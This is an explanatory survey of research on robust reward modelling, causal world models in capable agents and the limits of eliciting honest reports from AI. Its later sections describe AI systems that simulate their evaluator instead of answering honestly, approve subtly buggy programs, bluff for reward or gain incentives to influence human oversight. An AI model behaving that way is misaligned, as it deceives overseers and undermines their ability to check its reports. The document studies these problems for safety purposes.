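1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. This list is the "causal rubric".
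2. The language model rewrites an answer to improve or damage one attribute, with as few other changes as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. Pairs of answers are attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Neither answer addresses the new question, so differences in length or formatting should not earn either of them a higher score.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

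With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The second sum is smallest when tied answers get equal scores. The model from the example that favors long answers would add 0.92 to this sum for each tie between a long and a short answer, compared with a minimum of 0.69.

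Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They compared it with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the results for reward models that compare two answers directly:

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
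| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Most of the advantage over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On Gemma-2-9B, safety accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. On the difficult chat questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.7%, down from 64.8% with RRM.

The paper also includes a theorem that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes perfect rewrites that flip one attribute and hold the other causal ones fixed, and that spurious attributes are never effects of causal ones. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's reason for needing the unrelated questions, which is that making an answer clearer may also change its length.

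Counterfactual pairs can also target specific biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tunes reward models on added examples that teach them to disfavour particular features, and reports consistent improvements for length, jargon and vagueness. But disagreement with human judgments rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not overvalued those two features before this training, so it overcorrected.

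### Penalties for dependence on a nuisance

Some counterfactuals are hard to write. Wang and colleagues give the example of turning a 100-word answer into a 50-word one that is otherwise the same. They avoid the problem by penalizing a statistical trace of the bias. The developer names a nuisance attribute $Z$, such as length, and sorts the training answers into bins by its value. Training then penalizes differences between the distributions of scores in different bins:

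$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m, m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

Under the paper's causal model, a score that is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ must be statistically independent of it, but independence does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers on maths questions and to short answers on everything else could have the same distribution of scores in every length bin, even though length affects its scores on every question. The penalty can also make scores less accurate, because if good answers tend to be longer, an accurate score will not be independent of length. A "conditional"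 version applies the penalty separately among preferred and among rejected answers, which allows preferred answers to be longer on average.

To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues put the words "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were sycophantic for 92.7% of prompts. The basic penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

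The better version of the penalty varied across other biases. For restaurant reviews in which mentions of price misled the model, the conditional penalty almost eliminated the bias and raised accuracy on reviews that mentioned price from 71% to 99%. For film reviews that mentioned music, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the basic penalty raised it to 88% but left most of the bias in place. A developer would have to choose between the two without knowing which correlations will stop holding in deployment, much as in the DomainBed study.

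The penalty works only on attributes the developer has thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part to try to avoid this limitation. The score depends only on the causal part, which passes through a bottleneck that limits how much information it can carry. A second predictor learns to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

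It is not obvious why this should work. If length predicts the raters' choices in training, the second predictor would exploit it, so training pushes information about length out of the non-causal part. Only the bottleneck in the objective discourages that information from ending up in the causal part, and the bottleneck also restricts useful information. The data come from a single environment, and the earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that one environment is enough to distinguish causes from features that reliably occur with them.

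Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, add outside information instead. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer, using four different answers to each prompt so that quirks of style tend to average out. A large reconstruction error suggests that the answer has little to do with the question, and the reward model's training takes this into account. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model. The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistically altered copy 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, so it measures little besides relevance. It can also misjudge a good refusal of a dangerous request, which looks off-topic next to an answer that complies, and Lu and colleagues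 had to switch the signal off when it conflicted too strongly with the raters' judgments.

### Can one attribute change alone?

Counterfactual pairs are only as good as the rewrites used to make them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, a paper from Veitch's group, found that language models change things they were told to leave alone. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. In one test, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked for rewrites that began with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A naive comparison would attribute this increase of 2 points entirely to the change in first letter, ignoring the effect of correcting typos.

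They correct for this by rewriting the rewrite. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, because both versions now had correct spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, the correct answer. The correction is unbiased if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. It would fail if, for example, the reward model deducted more for typos in formal answers.

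On leading reward models, the double rewrite estimated much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. If so, some debiasing work has addressed a problem that was smaller than it looked, and a reward model that passes a naive length test may have learned to penalize something else, such as complexity.

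Crome trains on single rewrites, which Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. Using both improved and damaged versions should cancel part of the error, since the rewritten answer is preferred in one kind of pair and rejected in the other. Cancellation is less likely when the attributes are naturally entangled. For example, it is hard to make an answer more helpful without adding anything to it.

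Demographic details are among the easiest attributes to isolate, because fixed rules can swap the relevant words. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between groups. The reward model they used also gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

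Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so comparing average scores across the male and female patients' prompts would not fairly test the answers. Demir and colleagues therefore took the answers written for the male patient, reworded them to refer to a woman, and scored them under the female patient's prompt alongside the answers written for her. They trained the model to shrink any difference between the two sets' average scores, and did the same in the other direction. This reduced the gaps while preserving quality. Because a patient's sex is sometimes medically relevant, the researchers labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter, under a policy they developed with domain experts, and trained for invariance only where it should not.

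### Biases that nobody listed

Most of these experiments introduce a known bias and measure how well a method removes it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), for example, uses the same flattering phrase as Wang and colleagues, and notes that most rival methods address only length. Success on such tests is weak evidence that a method would remove a bias no one has noticed, a limitation these methods share with worst-group training.

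Crome has the best evidence of wider benefits, since its training never specifies a spurious attribute. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on 23 transformations that keep an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant code. With Gemma-2-9B, it beat the alternatives on 21 of them. When used to pick the best of 32 answers, Crome made the choice a GPT-4 judge preferred in 45% of cases, compared with 22% for an ordinary reward model, and the rest were ties. Crome's lead grew with the number of candidates, and larger sets are more likely to contain an answer that exploits some rare flaw.

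This shows that Crome generalizes to biases outside its training list, but only over a limited range. Researchers had already thought of the transformations, and choosing among 32 answers is a much weaker search for flaws than long reinforcement learning. Crome also depends on a rubric written by a language model. If the rubric omits an attribute that matters, such as candour about uncertainty, Crome creates no training pairs for it, and if it includes something that merely looks like quality, Crome will strengthen the bias toward it.

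Researchers at large developers have worked on several of these methods. Srivastava and several colleagues were at Google DeepMind, Meta researchers worked on both the independence penalty and the demographic pairs, and Yupei Yang did the work on factored representations as an intern at Alibaba. But no developer is publicly known to have used any of these methods to train a released model. The 2025 paper on information-theoretic guidance left Meta's causal reward model out of its comparison because that model's code was not public.

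## What robust agents must know about cause and effect

The methods in the previous sections are designed to build causal structure into a system during training. Since 2024, researchers have also assumed that an agent already performs well after many distribution shifts, however it was trained, and proved what it must have learned about its environment.

### Decisions in a causal graph

These proofs use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. A square marks a decision, a diamond marks the utility, and circles mark the other variables, called chance variables. Dashed arrows into the square show what the agent observes before it chooses. The diagram comes with probabilities for the chance variables and a formula for the utility, while the agent's policy supplies the probabilities for the decision.

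*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a smart sprinkler. The month affects the rain, and the rain and the sprinkler affect how damp the lawn is. The utility rewards a damp lawn and penalizes wasted water. In the causal graph, the sprinkler therefore affects the utility both directly and through the lawn.

An early safety use of these diagrams was to find control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can raise its expected utility by influencing that variable. This requires a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. The sprinkler controller can have a control incentive over the lawn, as its designer intended, but not over the rain. Tom Everitt and others defined these incentives formally in 2021. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues for the Causal Incentives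 Working Group, discusses them.

A less welcome incentive can arise in a system that chooses articles for a reader and earns a reward for each click. The articles affect the reader's later opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing what the reader thinks. A designer can remove this incentive by instead rewarding the clicks predicted from a model of the reader's initial opinions. The articles may still change the reader's mind, but the system no longer gains from the change.

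The check's reliability depends on the accuracy of the causal graph, and nobody has a reliable graph for most real environments. The theorems below suggest that a sufficiently robust agent could supply such a graph.

### A bet that depends on the causal graph

Take two binary variables, $X$ and $Y$. Each equals 1 half of the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Either $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, and both graphs produce exactly the same training data. They differ when somebody forces $X$ to 1:

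$$P(Y = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(X = 1)) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } X \text{ causes } Y \\ 0.5 & \text{if } Y \text{ causes } X \end{cases}$$

An agent can now take a bet that wins 3 points if $Y = 1$ and loses 7 otherwise. If the chance of winning is $p$, the expected gain is $3p - 7(1 - p) = 10p - 7$, so the bet is worth taking only when $p$ is above 0.7. After $X$ is forced to 1, the expected gain is 2 points if $X$ causes $Y$ and −2 if $Y$ causes $X$.

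An agent that always bets has a regret of 0 in the first world and 2 in the second, and an agent that never bets has the reverse. Deciding by coin toss gives a regret of 1 in both. To guarantee less than 1, an agent has to act differently in the two worlds, and the training data give it no basis for doing so.

Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to covariate and label shifts involves a hidden causal discovery problem. Unlabelled inputs from the new environment can help solve it. If a shift in the labels also changes the distribution of inputs, the labels must cause the inputs.

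An observer can also work out the causal graph from the agent's bets. Suppose the observer tells the agent that $X$ will be forced to 1 with probability $q$, and that otherwise $Y$ will be forced to 0. If $X$ causes $Y$, the chance that $Y = 1$ is $0.9q$, so an optimal agent starts betting when $q$ passes $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. An observer who finds this switching point and knows the stakes can recover the 0.9 without seeing $Y$.

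If the agent declines the bet even at $q = 1$, the observer replaces "$Y$ forced to 0" with "$Y$ forced to 1". If the agent then switches at $q = 0.6$, the observer can infer a probability of 0.5, because $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7$. The observer repeats the procedure with $X$ forced to 0. If the two settings of $X$ give different probabilities for $Y$, then $X$ causes $Y$.

### The theorems of 2024

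Richens and Everitt turned this procedure into a general proof. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes. The shifts in the proof are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables. Examples are setting it to a constant or adding 2 to every value. A mixture of local interventions applies each one with a chosen probability. There are three theorems:

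1. If an agent's policy is optimal after every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility.
2. If its regret is at most $\delta$ after every such mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$. The recovered graph may miss weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.
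3. Conversely, a causal model is enough to find an optimal policy after any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. With a slightly wrong model, regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

The first two hold for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable might change the payoff's spread but never its average. Such a variable never affects which decision is best, so we cannot learn anything about it from the agent's decisions.

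The assumptions are demanding. The agent must know which shift has occurred, and its regret must stay low under all mixtures of local interventions on all chance variables, including those it cannot observe. The observer must know the utility function. The agent's decision may affect the utility directly but not by changing the environment. This condition allows image classification but rules out most robots. No single policy can be optimal in every environment, because an agent with such a policy could be robust without knowing anything.

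Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They imagined a doctor who prescribes pain relief for two diseases that nobody can observe but other treatments can cure. By curing one disease at a time and watching how the prescriptions change, an observer could learn how the diseases are related.

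The simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can therefore be far from optimal and still usually reveal the causal direction. But the researchers calculated these agents' policies from known environments, so the simulation does not show that ordinary training produces agents robust enough for the procedure to work.

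### Where the model is

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls the work a real advance but makes two objections. One is that the agent receives the intervention as an input, as if it could sense the world from outside, whereas real agents have to infer from their observations that something has changed. Richens and Everitt had already answered part of this objection. An agent that succeeds without being told about the shift could also succeed if told, by ignoring the information, so it must have the same knowledge as an agent that is told.

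The other objection is that the theorems concern only behaviour, while "world model" suggests something inside the agent. An enormous table that lists the right decision for every shift would satisfy the theorems. One could reconstruct a causal graph from the table, even though no part of the table would look like one. The post compares this with the classical theorem that a utility function can describe any person whose choices satisfy certain axioms. That theorem does not show that the person computes a utility function.

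I think this objection is right about the title and leaves the mathematics intact.

Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An interpretability researcher who looks for the model in a network's activations may not find it in a recognizable form.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) partly answers both objections. It studies an agent that is not told about the shift. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must arrive at the junction with different contents in its memory. Suppose that every near-optimal policy reaches the junction, that a wrong turn loses 1 point, and that discounting of later rewards is negligible. An agent with a regret of at most 0.1 must then have memory distributions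 in the two buildings that differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

This result concerns the agent's internal state, but it requires only that the memories differ. To reconstruct from the memory how actions change the world, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict each action's value for a set of simple test goals.

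### Agents that act on the world

The 2024 theorems do not cover the sprinkler, because it changes the lawn. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The extension also covers sequences of decisions in environments that the agent only partly observes.

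Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an early version of the algorithm, which again relies on switching points. This version needs exactly optimal policies and some prior knowledge of the graph around the decision, and it does not recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision directly affects. In the sprinkler example, it would not recover how watering changes the dampness of the lawn. An auditor would particularly want that part of the model, since it describes the effects of the agent's own actions.

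In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that are competent at many goals, rather than robust to shifts. Their agent acts in a single environment with finitely many states, all visible to it, and fixed transition probabilities. It receives goals of up to $n$ steps, sometimes with a choice of routes. For example, a maintenance robot could be told to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Its choice shows which route it is more likely to complete.

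The extraction algorithm uses many such either-or goals. One might require the agent to try an action 100 times and to commit in advance to either "at most 30 successes" or "more than 30". Moving the threshold reveals the probability of success implied by the agent's choices. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, the estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another satisfies

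$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.075. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is 0.22 at the same length but falls to 0.07 at 1,001 steps. An agent that is competent over long sequences therefore needs an accurate model, even if it often fails.

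The bound is much less informative about rare events. With $P = 0.001$ and the first set of numbers, the permitted error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. The agent could be competent by this standard and still act as if the event never happened, which matters if the event is a serious accident. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of an agent concerned only with the next state need not reveal anything about the size of these probabilities, because such an agent has to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work.

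This kind of world model is also narrower than the one in the 2024 theorems. It predicts the next state after each action, but it does not generally identify causal relations between parts of the same state, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. For example, if a state includes both the air pressure and the barometer reading, the model may not show which causes the other.

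Nayebi's own theorems require low regret only on average over a set of tasks, and they allow random choices and partial observation. The argument again uses bets. If an event has a 90% chance, an agent that backs the wrong side with probability $w$ loses a fraction $0.89w$ of the best achievable success rate. With a regret of 5% on such bets, it can back the wrong side at most about 6% of the time. Even-odds bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, so the observer has to vary the odds to learn its value.

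Even perfect performance on these tasks does not generally determine counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died under one treatment would have survived under another. Good performance also cannot show that an agent has learned a distinction that none of the tasks tested.

### Inspecting the model

Richens and Everitt see an opportunity for safety in these results. Developers increasingly use neural networks to control systems that people do not fully understand, such as fusion plasmas. If a controller is robust enough, people could extract a causal model from it and learn how the system works. Formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation also require causal models. Critics doubt that anyone can obtain these models in practice, but a capable agent would already contain one. Ceriscioli suggests that an agent's causal beliefs could show which parts of its environment it considers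 safe to manipulate, and that this might help to limit power-seeking. For example, an auditor could look for a causal path from the agent's decisions through human oversight to its utility.

The 2024 procedure for recovering an agent's causal model requires the agent's decisions under every shift, and an auditor who has those decisions already knows how the agent behaves. The causal model would still be more compact and easier to reason about, but recovering it would not avoid the dangerous tests. If the agent is a language model, the auditor could describe a shift instead of staging it, although the agent might respond differently to a description than to the real situation.

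Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how little an observer may learn from one environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, knows the exact effects of both in its training environment, and maximizes the rate of good outcomes according to its internal model. The outcome also depends on blood pressure and on hidden traits of the patient. In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Hospitals then want to use the system for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Two causal models fit all the training data but disagree about these patients:

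| Internal model | Success of treatment A | Success of treatment B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot rule out either choice. Prediction becomes easier if the forced value was common in training, or if the observer has data from several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, no amount of behaviour from the original environment lets the observer rule out any decision. They also prove that behaviour alone cannot establish whether an AI considers its decisions counterfactually fair, meaning that it would expect the same result if the person belonged to a different group.

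All these bounds assume that the observer knows what the AI is maximizing, or at least how closely it is related to the measured outcome. An observer who is wrong about the agent's goal will also misjudge its beliefs. In the earlier bet, an agent that required a chance of 0.8 before betting would switch at $q = 0.89$, and an observer who assumed it required 0.7 would infer a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.9.

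### A model that serves any goal

The third theorem also implies that if a causal model lets an agent pursue one utility, it contains the information needed to pursue any other utility that depends on the same variables. A hospital system that reliably relieves symptoms after all these shifts has the information needed to make the symptoms worse. Ceriscioli and Mohan show in their workshop paper that the behaviour of one robust agent can also be enough to calculate optimal policies for all the other agents in its environment.

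"Any goal" is too broad here, because the first two theorems guarantee knowledge only of variables upstream of the original utility. The hospital system, for example, need not know anything about the hospital's finances unless they affect symptoms. An agent may also have the information a new goal requires but not use it. The table of right decisions from the earlier objection would not plan for a new goal, though somebody could extract a model from it and give that model to a planner. An agent that already plans with an explicit model needs only a different objective.

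The worrying reading has fewer requirements than the other. An outside inspector needs a list of variables, the agent's true utility and its decisions under a vast range of shifts, but the agent can use its own knowledge without any of these. The number of queries alone could make inspection impractical. The extraction method for multi-step goals needs a number of test goals that grows with the square of the number of states, and 20 on-off variables already give more than a trillion pairs of states.

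### Real systems and the premises

Many trained systems, including the CoinRun agents and the fine-tuned image models of earlier sections, are much less robust than the theorems require, so the theorems do not imply that these systems have a complete causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less causal knowledge, but still some. The CoinRun agents fit that description, since they coped with new obstacles but ignored the coin.

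Some direct evidence suggests that networks learn more than surface correlations. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and others in which a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. Othello has a small board and fixed rules, so the relevant variables are known in advance, but nobody has a comparable list of variables for a system that writes software or advises patients.

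Building a causal graph into a system seems to help only under some conditions. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), models with and without a built-in graph had similar out-of-distribution errors when they could observe the whole environment. The graph helped when they could observe only part of it or when its layout changed. The paper also describes learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors with few interventions as "practically intractable", and many robots have to learn under those conditions.

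## Why correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

An auditor who cannot extract an AI's model of the world can still ask the AI questions, but this helps only if the answers match what the AI believes. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a capable AI to report what it believes about things its trainers cannot check. In June 2026, Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, formalized the problem using causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

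*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that predicts the footage correctly in those cases must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore attach a "reporter" to the model's internals and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on cases simple enough for people to label.

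Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts what the model represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers on the easy cases, so their training loss is identical. If the labellers make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the original report, held a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. According to its *ELK prize results*, most entries explored approaches the center had already considered.

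### Truthfulness and honesty

The main example in the 2026 paper is an AI that receives a report of temperature, rainfall and wind measurements, then gives an answer $D$ to a question $Q$ about the weather. Sunshine, $Y$, affects the measurements, but nobody measures it directly, so it is latent for both the AI and its developers. The training reward $U$ can depend only on variables the developers observe, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to $U$.

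Friedl and colleagues use two causal models. The objective model $\mathcal{M}^*$ describes the environment as it is, and the subjective model $\mathcal{M}^A$ describes it as the agent believes it to be. The answer $D = y$ is truthful if $Y$ really equals $y$. It is honest if $y$ is the agent's best guess:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \ \ge\ \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

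Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes before it answers.

Suppose the sun shines on 80% of days with a warm, dry report, and the AI knows this. "Sunny" is then an honest answer on all such days, though it is false on a fifth of them. An honest answer can also be false because the AI's model is mistaken. If the wind gauge jams and the AI doesn't know, it may honestly answer "no wind" on a windy day. But if the AI knows about the jam and infers a strong wind from the other readings, yet answers "no wind" because its graders rely on the same gauge, that answer is dishonest even if the day happens to be calm.

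Developers cannot observe the AI's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to rewarding honesty for agents whose observations determine the value of $Y$ with certainty and whose regret is below some threshold. Richens and Everitt's world-model theorem implies that an agent with low enough regret gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct. An agent with less information may sometimes be wrong, but if it is trying to earn a reward for true answers, its best guess is still the answer with the highest expected reward.

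All this assumes that the agent is pursuing that reward. Economists can design auctions in which bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because the winner gets the object. A deployed AI usually receives nothing for an honest answer, so training has to produce an agent that is honest anyway.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Formally, an agent is a map from distribution shifts to policies. It is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each. The definition does not refer to goals or plans, and Friedl and colleagues claim that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. We examine that claim in a later section.

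Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde{U}$ some other objective, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of training distributions.

- **Goal-environment ambiguity.** The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if the two objectives have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** An agent misgeneralizes on new distributions if it is robustly capable by the standard of $U$ on $\mathcal{S}$, and robustly capable by the standard of some $\tilde{U}$ on the new distributions, where its policies are very poor by the standard of $U$.

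Requiring the agent to still be optimal for something rules out plain incompetence. CoinRun is ambiguous in this sense when the coin is always at the end of the level.

The impossibility lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde{U}$, and on some distribution outside $\mathcal{S}$ every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly as measured by $U$. Then the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ everywhere. This agent is also optimal for $U$ on $\mathcal{S}$, so the method may output it, but it does very badly on the other distribution as measured by $U$.

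Ambiguity in this strict sense disappears once one training distribution distinguishes the two goals. In practice, a few examples that distinguish them may not be enough, as in the maze experiments with cheese.

### Imitating the evaluator

To apply the lemma to honesty, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator $E$, which makes its best guess at the right answer and rewards the agent for matching it. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator. This concept generalizes the human simulator from 2021, since the evaluator could also be a program.

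Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or buggy, and the agent earns one point for each label it matches. An honest agent reports whether it believes the program is correct, while a simulator reports what it expects the engineer to say. With invented numbers, and an agent that can recognize every bug, the average scores are:

| The engineer's labels | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
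|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 20 programs at random | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong on all 20 programs with one subtle kind of bug | 980 | 1,000 |

Random mistakes do no harm, because the simulator cannot predict them and does best by giving the true answer. Systematic mistakes favour the simulator. If the engineer notices a certain kind of bug with probability $q$, calling such a program buggy scores $q$ on average and calling it correct scores $1 - q$. The honest answer therefore scores higher only if the engineer notices the bug more than half the time.

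An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. According to the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. The theorem relies on Richens and Everitt to establish that the agent knows about these mistakes and, like their result, requires that the decision affect only the utility. It therefore does not cover an adviser whose answers change what people do.

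The second theorem covers the first row of the table. If the evaluator is always right in training but wrong on some distribution outside it, a method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the simulator. After training on the 1,000 correctly labelled programs, the developers might use the agent to check 100 programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer. The honest agent would flag all 100, but the simulator would approve them all, and the engineer would see nothing wrong with the simulator's answers. This theorem and the lemma behind it hold without the condition about the agent's effects on the world.

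Real training does not always reach an optimal policy. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the code example with language models. They gave the model a reward of $b$ whenever it called a program correct, without checking. If the model called the program buggy, it had to supply an input on which the program failed, and it received $r$ if a checker confirmed the failure. On a buggy program, a model whose counterexamples work with probability $p$ receives $pr$ on average for an honest attempt and $b$ for falsely calling the program correct, so honesty should survive when $pr/b$ is above 1. For a code model with $p = 0.735$, the reward for a confirmed bug must be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked approval.

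The rule held in tests on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where no run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty. Developers can therefore offset a known error in the feedback by changing the payoffs, but only within limits, because at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

One of the logic experiments also shows how much the order of training matters. The base model's $p$ was 0.66 and the ratio 0.92, so the reward for a valid honest answer was about 1.39 times the reward for a bluff. A model that always produced valid answers would have earned more by being honest. But the model produced too few valid answers early on, and after 160 steps it was honest on at most 47% of the instances where bluffing was possible. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained the same model first with a reward only for valid proofs and refutations, and later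 switched to the same harsher rewards as before. It stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

### Is training indifferent?

The paper's abstract states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem also requires the strategy to be indifferent between capable agents, which does not follow from depending only on behaviour. For example, gradient descent might always find the honest agent among all those that earn full reward, perhaps because that agent is simpler or closer to the pretrained model.

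Indifference also depends partly on what the developers know, since a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Better knowledge of how networks generalize could therefore make the theorem's premise false without any change in the training method. Given this definition, the conclusion is only a small step from the premise. The theorem's main contribution is to show that an evaluation simulator is always among the candidates and that correct labels cannot exclude it. It does not estimate how likely the simulator is.

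Training could plausibly favor either an honest reporter or a simulator of the evaluator. An honest reporter can use what the AI already represents, while a simulator also needs a model of the evaluator, which is harder to learn if evaluators vary and the AI does not know their methods. But language models spend most of their training predicting what people would write, which is close to the simulator's task.

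Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested which features such methods pick up. They trained some classifiers on a language model's activations using easy labelled questions, and built others without labels. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. On politicians' statements, nearly all methods tracked political leaning better than truth, even when the prompt was about truth.

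A classifier trained only on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same method scored 0.67 with a smaller language model, and no method was reliable across the tests. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models, so their results are only indirect evidence about what reward training would produce. Still, the results make it hard to assume that truth is the first feature a learner will find.

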